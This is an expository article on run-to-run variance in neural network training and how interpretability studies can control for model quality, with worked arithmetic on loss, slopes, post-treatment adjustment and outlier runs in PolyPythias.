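# Run-to-run variance of trained model quality as a control in interpretability studies

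## What differs when the same network is trained twice

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Training starts with random weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) and adjusts them over many steps until the network does its task well. Because chance enters this process at several points, training the same network twice produces two copies that differ internally and score slightly differently on the same test.

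Variation between training runs complicates comparisons of trained networks' internals. A structural difference between two networks may be due to chance in a single training run. It may also accompany a difference in quality, if the better network has tidier or messier internals because it is better. Researchers can judge both possibilities against the run-to-run variance of quality, which they measure by training a network several times, changing only the random choices, and recording how much its performance varies.

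A recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except the random seed: the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight change). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) calls this a training configuration. A run is one complete training of a network under a recipe.

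### What a seed fixes

Training programs get random numbers from a generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same generator with the same seed gives the same sequence. That sequence determines the network's initial weights and the order of the data, and therefore which examples share a batch, the group used for one weight update. It also determines random operations during training, such as dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Training programs for image classifiers usually also crop and flip the pictures at random.

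A published "seed" controls more of this randomness in some studies than in others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fifty training runs of small language models, varied both the initial weights and the batches. Its code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words), so changing the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the weights and dropout but was not passed to the program that shuffles the data. All three runs of each recipe therefore used the same batches in the same order, and the paper treats the spread among them as a lower bound on run-to-run variation.

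How much a study underestimates run-to-run variance by varying only one seed probably depends on the length of training. Jordan used separate seeds for initial weights, data order and image augmentation, and trained a small classifier thousands of times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With four passes through the data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After 64 passes, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158. In long training, one source of randomness seems to be enough to produce nearly all of the spread.

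### What a seed leaves open

The seed does not control rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In a format with four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each addition rounds back down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Training consists largely of such sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes.

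*DASH* (2026) traces one source of variation between runs to the step that computes how the weights in a language model's attention layers should change. Groups of threads add their contributions to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and that order differs between runs. Forcing a fixed order can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. For cuDNN, a library of low-level GPU routines, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, put the performance penalty at about 15%. They also point out that researchers can switch this kind of randomness on or off but cannot seed it.

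*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) tested how much hardware alone makes training runs differ. With all deliberate randomness removed, runs on a CPU gave identical predictions, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps and the finished networks' predictions differed noticeably. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used training library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

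*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. Determinism means that the same machine with the same software gives the same result every time, while reproducibility means that different hardware gives the same result to the last bit. Even the random numbers aren't reproducible, because a CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences from the same seed. A seed therefore identifies a run only if the machine and software are also specified.

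Engineers can make training exactly repeatable, even across different hardware, but it then runs more slowly. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model so that an outsider can replay every training step exactly on other hardware, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the language model DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. Repeatability helps with audits and debugging, but run-to-run variance remains a scientific problem because a repeatable run is still only one of the many that the same recipe could have produced.

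### Why the last digit matters

A change as small as a rounding error can make two training runs produce different networks. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image classifier deterministically, then trained it again after changing one first-layer weight by a single bit. After three passes through the data, the two copies had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85%, though both finished at about 90%. When they repeated this with other weights, single-bit changes produced roughly as much variation in quality as every other source of randomness. Jordan got a similar result by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered and unaltered copies disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for copies trained with entirely different seeds.

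It is less clear when in training this sensitivity ends. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with identical noise and disturbed one of each pair at a chosen moment. An early change to a single weight reliably made the two networks diverge, but the effect weakened quickly for later changes. Summers and Dinneen found that the sensitivity lasted longer. Accuracy still varied nearly as much when they introduced randomness only after the first 50 of 500 passes. The experiments are not quite comparable, because Kwok and colleagues disturb a network once, while Summers and Dinneen keep introducing new random choices until training ends.

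### One draw from a distribution

We can therefore treat a trained network as a sample. Jordan writes $h \sim \mathcal{H}_A$, where $\mathcal{H}_A$ is the distribution over networks defined by the recipe $A$, and $h$ is the network drawn by one run. Any number computed from $h$ is then a random variable, whether it describes the network's quality or its internals. The between-run standard deviation is the standard deviation of such a number over runs that differ only in seed, and $s$ is its estimate from a sample of runs. Van der Wal and colleagues use the between-run standard deviation to quantify stability.

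*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact and the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers have studied BERT, a text model from Google, mostly through a few released checkpoints (saved copies of the network). A finding from one checkpoint holds for that artifact but may not hold for the training procedure in general. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new copies so that other researchers could check whether it does.

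Models from two training runs also differ in their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. After an initial uniform phase, the models' predictions converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, where the second convergence never occurred.

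### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

For a language model, "quality" usually means loss on held-out text, that is, text that played no part in training. The model reads the text and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. The loss is the average surprise:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better, and the loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $P = e^{L}$. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

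Some papers report loss and others report perplexity. If the loss rises by a small amount $d$, in nats, perplexity rises from $P$ to $Pe^{d}$, which is about $P(1+d)$. At perplexity 20, a change of 0.01 nats therefore moves perplexity by about 0.2. The approximation fails for large changes: an increase of half a nat takes perplexity from 20 to 33, not 30. Dividing a small change in perplexity by $P$ gives the approximate change in loss. Summers and Dinneen trained a small language model with a test perplexity of 75.49 and found a between-run standard deviation of 0.18 to 0.20, or about 0.0025 nats. At perplexity 20, the same spread in loss would correspond to a perplexity spread of only 0.05, so a reader needs to know the perplexity level to interpret a perplexity gap.

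Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged it over multiple-choice tasks in science, reading and common sense. Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss because a shift in probabilities affects it only when the model's top choice changes. It can also vary more between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that many benchmark accuracies varied greatly across seeds while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed relatively stable. The same paper warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, so perplexity is not necessarily the better control just because it is more stable.

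### The parts that interpretability studies measure

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of similar blocks. For each token a block takes in a vector $x$ and computes, in the notation of Donaghy and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

where Norm rescales the vector. Both parts of the block add their output to what was there before, and this running sum, passed from block to block, is the residual stream. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which moves information to a token from earlier tokens according to its own pattern of weights. The MLP part consists of neurons, units that each compute one number from the incoming vector.

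A circuit is a group of such components that together perform an identifiable function. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which one head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a vector from inside the model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of "features". An automated interpretability score measures how explainable a neuron or feature is. A language model describes the texts that activate it, and a model uses that description to predict activations on new text. The score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations.

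A structural measure is any number computed from a network's internals. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses a simple one, the average share of attention that a head gives to the previous token.

### Two kinds of comparison

Some studies compare runs of one recipe. They want to know whether a circuit is there every time, or was a quirk of the network that someone happened to open. Trott applied the measure just described to nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, the model family that PolyPythias extends. Heads that attend to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 in run after run, but their position in the network was less consistent. (The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nothing ties head 1 of layer 3 in one run to head 1 of layer 3 in another.)

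When a study trains the same network several times, researchers can use each run's loss to check the sample. If a circuit appears in nine runs but not the tenth, and the tenth has an ordinary loss, the network probably learned another way to do the task. A much worse loss suggests that the training run may have failed. Researchers can also use the losses to see whether a structural measure varies with quality among runs of the same training recipe.

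Other studies compare runs of two training recipes to test, for example, whether one optimizer or architecture produces cleaner internal structure than another. Differences in model quality could also explain the results of these studies, because two recipes seldom perform equally well and internal structure may change with performance. Researchers therefore have to show that the structural difference between the recipes is larger than the spread among runs of each recipe. They also have to show either that the recipes perform equally well or that the structural difference remains after adjusting for quality.

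Comparisons of single runs skip the first of these steps, usually without comment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that the project repeatedly judged one recipe worse than another because it scored lower. It had assumed, without testing, that a second run of the better recipe would return the same score. When the project varied the seed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that papers usually quote.

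The measured direction of a small real effect can also change from one seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with a version that begins on synthetic data, within each of three seeds. For every category of downstream task, the difference had the same sign in all three seeds. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a study with one seed could have reported either harm or benefit. Sellam and colleagues call a design paired when both versions of a network start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so that random variation in that checkpoint affects both. This kind of pairing is usually impossible when the two versions have different architectures.

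### A worked case

Take an invented example. A team trains one network with a standard optimizer and one with a new optimizer. The standard network has a perplexity of 20.3 and the new one 20.0, a gap of 0.3, or about 0.015 nats. The average automated interpretability score is 0.50 in the standard network and 0.55 in the new one, which is 10% higher. The team would like to conclude that the new optimizer makes networks more interpretable. That may be true, but a reader who has only these four numbers cannot rule out the following:

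- Another run with the standard optimizer would have scored 0.55 as well. Nobody has measured the between-run standard deviation of the score.
- The optimizers are equally good on average, the new one happened to get a lucky run, and lucky runs have higher scores.
- The new optimizer really does lower the loss, and anything else that lowered it by 0.015 nats, such as longer training with the standard optimizer, would raise the score just as much. More seeds would not expose this, because the gap would come back every time.
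- One of the two is an outlier run, with a quality far outside the range of other runs of its recipe. With one run each, there is no range to compare it with.
- The difference comes from the measurement. If the scores describe features from a sparse autoencoder, that autoencoder had a seed of its own, and the model that writes the descriptions may word them differently on a second try.
- Better networks tend to score lower on this measure, in which case the quality gap hides part of the optimizer's effect and 10% is too small.

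## Comparisons across quality levels: does internal structure change with performance?

In the invented example, the new optimizer's lower loss (by 0.015 nats) may account for part of the 0.05 rise in the interpretability score. Let $g$ be the quality gap, the number of nats by which the new network beats the old one, and let $b$ be the rise in the score for each nat that the loss falls. The measured difference in the score is then

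$$\Delta S = \tau + b\,g$$

where $\tau$ is the difference that would remain between two equally good networks. A single comparison gives only the sum. This is the confounding argument for a quality control. It matters only if $b$ differs from zero, and that depends on the structural measure.

### Networks that perform better tend to be more alike

The older evidence is about how similar networks are to one another. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared image classifiers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given one layer from each of two networks and the same pictures, CCA finds the weighted sum of neurons in one layer that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other, then the next best pair, and so on. Morcos and colleagues turned the resulting correlations $\rho_i$ into a distance,

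$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

One study compared five networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels to five trained with one fixed shuffle of those labels. Both groups reached almost zero training loss, but a network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing them, which does not help it classify new pictures. The early layers were equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks that generalized were much more similar to one another than the networks that memorized were. Two memorizing networks differed from each other as much as a memorizing network differed from a generalizing one.

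A further experiment varied the number of filters per layer from 0.25 to 7 times the usual number. Wider networks were more alike and more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. This correlation cannot be read as a measurement of $b$, because width and accuracy changed together and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because a newer measure has replaced the one they used. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed that neither CCA nor any other statistic unchanged by invertible linear transformations can meaningfully measure similarity when a layer has more dimensions than there are data points. They proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.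 The flaw probably does not invalidate the 2018 result, since Morcos and colleagues compared layers of at most a few hundred filters on a dataset with tens of thousands of images.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made the link between similarity and performance much better known. They grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could solve, then measured the similarity of two networks as the share of each picture's $k$ nearest neighbours that the networks had in common. Models in the more capable groups were more alike. They also compared language models with vision models, using pictures and their captions, and found that similarity rose linearly with how well the language model predicted text. They attributed these results to good models converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They noted that the similarity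 between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Some of this trend came from the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that even unrelated networks score above zero on similarity measures. For CKA, the chance level grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the width of the layers and $n$ the number of inputs, so wider networks look more alike even if they have nothing in common. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, which is 1% with 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs and does not depend on width. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances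 of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling how inputs were paired across the two networks, recomputing the same maximum each time, and counting only the similarity above the resulting chance level. After the correction, the convergence that CKA had shown largely disappeared, while nearest-neighbour overlap kept its trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also lists SVCCA, the method Morcos and colleagues had set out to improve, among the measures that lose the trend. However, Morcos and colleagues had taken a precaution against width effects by comparing 128 random filters at every network size.

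The matter is not settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend, because the maximum's chance level grows with the number of dimensions the layers effectively use. In the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign.

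In a study that compares recipes, $b$ depends on the measure, even among measures that are all meant to capture similarity. The better models in these collections were also often larger, or were trained with different data and objectives, so the trends across them are a poor guide to the effect of a small change in loss within one recipe.

### Shared neurons become more common during training

Comparing checkpoints avoids most of those differences, because the architecture and the data stay the same. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models from independent training runs after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. They recorded each neuron's activations on 5 million tokens and looked for the neuron in another run whose activations correlated best with them. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other run's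 layer, which mixes its neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then to 5.71%. With a stricter cutoff of 0.6, it rose from 2.00% to 2.35% and then to 2.41%, so the pattern does not depend on the choice of cutoff. One reason to expect a link with quality is that switching off the universal neurons, about one in twenty, changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the others changed them very little.

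Most of the increase came between the first two checkpoints. Loss also usually falls more slowly late in training, so the increase could be linked to model quality or just as well to training time. Nandan and colleagues report how much the loss rises when they switch neurons off, but not the held-out loss of the intact models at each checkpoint, which we would need to convert the increase across checkpoints into a value of $b$.

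### Interpretability scores that barely register training

Other structural measures hardly change even when model quality differs greatly. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these random versions were the networks before training. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input).

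They computed automated interpretability scores for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing consistent to describe.

The trained and random networks differ in quality far more than two recipes in a serious comparison would. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, and a random transformer does essentially no better. If the score hardly changes over a range of several nats, its average slope with respect to loss is close to zero. The slope could still be steep within part of that range. The average also isn't close to zero for every model, since random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

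One measure of the same features did change with training. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which suggests that the features there were more abstract. In random models it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

Part of the insensitivity may come from the autoencoders and the scoring. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. If random parts lower the score so little, a slightly better language model has little room to raise it.

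A small $b$ makes the quality control easier to satisfy, but it can also indicate a problem with the measure. If a trained network and a random one score about the same, a study needs other evidence that a difference in score between two optimizers reflects what the networks learned. Each study should therefore test how its own structural measure responds to quality rather than rely on results for a different measure.

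### From a slope to a bound

Once researchers have an estimate of $b$, the calculation takes one line. If the score rises by 0.5 for each nat that the loss falls, a quality gap of 0.02 nats accounts for

$$0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$$

of a difference in score. If the recipes differ by 0.05 in score, quality accounts for a fifth of that. If they differ by 0.012, it accounts for nearly all of it. The loss should come from the networks whose internals the study measured, on the same held-out text, since another run of the same recipe may have a different loss.

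Losses from repeated runs of one recipe are usually too close together to estimate the slope, although the runs would otherwise suit this purpose because they differ only by chance. In Summers and Dinneen's small language model, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.0025 nats between runs. With a slope of 0.5, a difference that size would change the interpretability score by about 0.001, which is too small to detect with any current score. Researchers therefore need models whose losses differ more, such as earlier checkpoints or models of other sizes.

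Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide enough numbers for a rough real example. They trained small language models with MLP layers of different widths on simple children's stories. They scored the interpretability of 100 neurons in each model with an automated yes-or-no test, where guessing gives 0.5. Loss across their models was roughly proportional to $M^{-0.038}$, where $M$ is the width multiplier, and they matched the ordinary dense model at $M=4$ to a network with a loss of 1.466. These figures give approximate losses for the other two dense models they scored.

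| Width multiplier | Approximate loss (nats) | Interpretability score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

From the narrowest model to the widest, the loss falls by about 0.19 nats and the score rises by 0.102, a slope of about 0.5 per nat. But if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.03 to 0.18, so the slope could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.9. All the models shared one random seed, so these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

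A careful bound uses the upper end of that range. In the invented example, a slope of 0.9 per nat and a gap of 0.015 nats account for 0.0135 of the 0.05 difference. For quality to explain the whole difference, the slope would have to be $0.05/0.015$, or about 3.3 per nat, more than three times the upper estimate. A slope taken from models of children's stories proves nothing about another network, but a critic who attributes the whole difference to quality would have to show that the slope in that network is about 3.3 per nat or steeper.

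### When the slope cannot be trusted

The calculation assumes that the score depends on the loss in the same way whatever causes the loss to change. This often fails late in training, because internal structure keeps changing after the loss has levelled off. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) followed an 8-layer model trained on chess games and measured coverage, which is how well the best single feature identifies each fact about the board, such as a white king on a given square. Coverage kept rising after validation loss plateaued, so the slope of score against loss has almost no meaning there.

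In the same paper, a dense chess model had a coverage of 0.356. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only a few of its subnetworks, reached 0.428 after starting from the dense model's trained weights and training further. The dense model reached 0.377 when trained for the same extra time, so additional training alone accounts for 0.021 of the apparent gain of 0.072. If the loss barely moved during that extra training, an adjustment based on loss would have missed nearly all of that 0.021.

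The internals of language models can also change while performance stays about the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints with matching performance, taken after 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The checkpoints shared many of their most important features, but each also had features that mattered mainly in that checkpoint. In an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), validation loss flattened in the second half of pretraining, while concept independence loss, an interpretability metric, rose sharply in the final third. Similarly, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that many CCA correlations were still changing well after performance had settled. They regarded the corresponding directions as noise that the task did not need.

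Another weakness of slopes from different model sizes is that size can affect the measure directly. Korznikov and colleagues' wider networks can spread the same computation over more neurons, which could make each neuron easier to describe even at the same loss. If so, the slope of 0.5 includes an effect of width, and applying it to two optimizers at one width would overcorrect. The estimate is more believable if checkpoints and model sizes give similar slopes. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints from every tenth of training for all 35 models, so other researchers could make that comparison.

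A straight line may also be wrong over a wide range of losses. Trained and random networks are many nats apart, and the average slope between them is weak evidence about the slope over the last 0.02 nats. Some badly performing Pythia runs also have unusual parameters because training failed, and the slope of a line fitted through one of them would mostly reflect that failure. The points used to fit the line should therefore come from healthy runs with losses close to those being compared. Estimating the slope separately for each recipe is also worthwhile. If the score rises by 0.2 per nat under one optimizer and 0.8 under the other, no single correction works for both, and the size of $\tau$ depends on the loss at which the researchers compare them.

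### Quality is itself a result of the recipe

A more basic objection is that quality is a post-treatment variable, meaning that it comes after the choice of recipe and partly results from it. A confounder would instead influence both the choice of recipe and the network's structure. Statisticians warn against adjusting for a post-treatment variable as if it were a confounder.

Holding the loss fixed changes which effect of the optimizer is measured. Suppose the new optimizer lowers the loss and the lower loss makes the network more interpretable. Someone deciding whether to switch optimizers should count that improvement, because they would get it, so they need the total effect. Holding the loss fixed removes the improvement and leaves the direct effect, the part that does not pass through quality. A researcher needs the direct effect to learn whether the optimizer does anything to the network's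 internals beyond making the network better.

Adjusting for quality can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose that the runs of each recipe vary in some unmeasured way, such as how favourable the initial weights happen to be. Call this luck $U$ and measure it by the number of nats it takes off the loss. Let $R$ be 1 for the new optimizer and 0 for the old one, and suppose that

$$L = L_0 - 0.02R - U, \qquad S = S_0 + 0.5\,U$$

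The new optimizer lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. Neither the optimizer nor the loss affects the score, which depends only on luck. Luck averages out over many runs, so the two optimizers have equal average scores and the unadjusted comparison correctly gives an effect of zero.

If two runs, one from each recipe, have the same loss, the run with the new optimizer must have had 0.02 nats less luck, because the optimizer itself lowered the loss by 0.02 nats. Its score is therefore lower by $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$, and the matched comparison makes a harmless optimizer look harmful. The slope calculation goes wrong in the same way. Within each recipe, the score rises by 0.5 for every nat that the loss falls, so the researchers would subtract 0.01 from a difference of zero. More runs would not help, because the losses and scores would be exactly the same if lower loss really did raise the score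 and the optimizer directly lowered the score by 0.01.

Training time is one plausible candidate for $U$. Longer training lowers the loss, and in the chess model it kept improving coverage after the loss had stopped falling. Matching by hand can also introduce such a difference. Stopping the better recipe early changes its training time, and using a smaller network changes its width, as when Korznikov and colleagues matched a wide sparse network with a dense one an eighth as wide.

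Quality is still worth controlling for, because networks of equal quality can differ internally and a matched comparison can detect those differences. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates and initial weights. All reached similar training loss, and many had similar test accuracy, but their internals fell into five groups that corresponded to the learning rate.

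It is sensible to report both comparisons and state which effect each one estimates. The unadjusted difference, taken over several runs, estimates the total effect of the recipe. The matched or adjusted difference estimates the direct effect, provided that no unmeasured factor affects both quality and structure. In the invented example, a slope of 0.5 would give a difference of 0.05 without adjustment and about 0.043 with it. If repeated runs confirmed those figures, the choice of comparison would hardly matter.

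Adjusting for loss can sometimes change the conclusion substantially. If the adjusted difference is close to zero and the unadjusted one is not, the new optimizer does produce more interpretable networks, but perhaps only because it lowers the loss. The team can test this by training the standard network for longer until its loss matches. If the difference appears only after adjustment, it could be a real direct effect that the change in quality had cancelled out, or it could be the artefact in the example with luck. The team can't tell which from the losses and scores alone. They would have to change the loss in some other way, such as by using more data, and see whether the score moves as the slope predicts.

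## Repeated pretraining runs: how much quality varies

The 0.015-nat gap in loss between the two networks in the invented example could be due to chance, although the arithmetic about slopes treats it as a real difference between the optimizers. If the between-run standard deviation of the loss is $s$, the gap between two single runs of one recipe has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. With $s = 0.002$, that is about 0.003 nats, and a gap of 0.015 would almost never occur by chance. With $s = 0.01$, it is about 0.014 nats, and a gap of 0.015 or more would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Published estimates of $s$ for language models include values as small as 0.002 and as large as 0.01.

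### The collections of repeated runs

Estimating $s$ takes several complete pretraining runs that differ only in seed, which few groups can afford. Van der Wal and colleagues list the earlier collections of such runs. Besides the MultiBERTs, the list includes ten GPT-2 runs with 124 million or 355 million parameters and 600 checkpoints per run, which Karamcheti and colleagues at Stanford released in 2021 under the name Mistral. The largest model in the list is a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 design, which Madaan and colleagues trained ten times in 2024, on 210 billion tokens each time. They did not release the checkpoints, so other researchers cannot examine the networks' internals.

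PolyPythias has more models, all of them smaller, with ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and 154 checkpoints per run. Each run trains for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. Six extra runs at 160 million parameters separate the two effects of a seed, with three changing only the data and three changing only the initial weights. Three runs of each kind are too few to say which source matters more. The two variances may not add up to the total, since Jordan found that in long training one source alone produces nearly the full spread.

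Van der Wal and colleagues mostly analyse accuracy, internal representations and parameter statistics, and refer readers to the public training logs for the losses. They conclude that pretraining is largely stable. Apart from two runs, accuracy at a given model size was consistent across seeds.

Individual answers were much less consistent. For each question, they compared the answer from each seed with the answer from seed 0 and computed Cohen's kappa,

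$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four options, if the models choose each option equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25 and a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer on about 62% of questions. The early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin with the same wrong default answer.

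### Two bad runs out of fifty

At 410 million parameters, the runs with seeds 3 and 4 had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss), and their benchmark scores dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues identified both runs as outliers, first with a simple rule and then with a statistical model of the weights.

The outlier rule uses final accuracy on the four tasks where every model beats guessing: ARC-Easy and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (physical common sense) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). A run counts as an outlier if its accuracy is more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs for that task and model size. Only two seeds, both at 410M, were reported as outliers.

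This rule can miss bad runs in a small set, because two bad runs together inflate the standard deviation that the rule depends on. Statisticians call this masking. With ten runs, at most one can score below the limit of −2 on any one task. To see why, let $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$ be the rescaled scores on one task, so that $\sum z_i = 0$ and $\sum z_i^2 = 10$. If two runs both scored below −2, their squares would add up to more than 8. Their sum would be below −4, so the other eight scores would have to add up to more than 4, and the squares of those eight would add up to more than $4^2/8 = 2$. All ten squares would then add up to more than 10, which is impossible.

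False alarms are also likely. If accuracies were normally distributed, roughly five to seven of the 200 combinations of run and task would fall outside the limits by chance. A single bad score is weak evidence unless something else supports it, such as a loss spike.

The statistical model is a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence of measurements as the output of a system that moves among a few unobserved states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state has its own typical measurements. Here the measurements are 14 statistics of the network's weights and biases at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted one five-state model for each network size. They call each run's path through the states a training map.

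Healthy runs moved through the states in one direction. The two outliers entered the third state early, skipped the fourth and later went back to an earlier one. During the skipped step, the weights of healthy runs became smaller and less varied. In the outliers, the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, first became more varied and then abruptly less so, as performance dropped. The outliers had begun to diverge from the healthy runs long before their benchmark scores got worse.

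Even so, the maps did not give a usable early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used linear regression on the counts to predict the run's final accuracy. For the 410M models, the counts explained 99% of the variance, but the prediction was reliable only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which point about 84% of the compute has been used. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the counts are totals over all of training. Healthy 410M runs reached the last state at about step 114,000 on average, so before then the counts cannot show how long a run will stay there.

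The 99% also needs some caution because the five counts have a fixed total, which leaves four free predictors, and even meaningless ones would explain four ninths of the variance among ten runs on average. At the four smaller sizes, the counts explained between 3% and 75% of the variance, which is compatible with chance. The method seems to detect failure, but there is little sign that it can rank healthy runs.

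Seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the variance among the published regression values for the ten 410M seeds. These values, one per seed, appear to be predicted scores in standard deviations, because they add up to zero and their variance is about what the regression explains. Eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49, seed 3 is at −0.57, and seed 4 is at −2.80. Seed 3 is well within two standard deviations of the mean, so its loss spikes are a better reason than its score to treat it separately.

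A simple formula describes the general case. Suppose that healthy runs have a standard deviation $s$ and that a share $p$ of all runs fail and end with a loss $D$ nats higher. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = s^2 + p(1-p)D^2$$

If $s = 0.002$, $p = 0.04$ (two runs in fifty) and $D = 0.1$ nats (an invented value), the standard deviation over all runs is about 0.02, ten times that of the healthy runs. But a study with three runs has an 88% chance of including no failed run, in which case it would probably report a standard deviation near 0.002.

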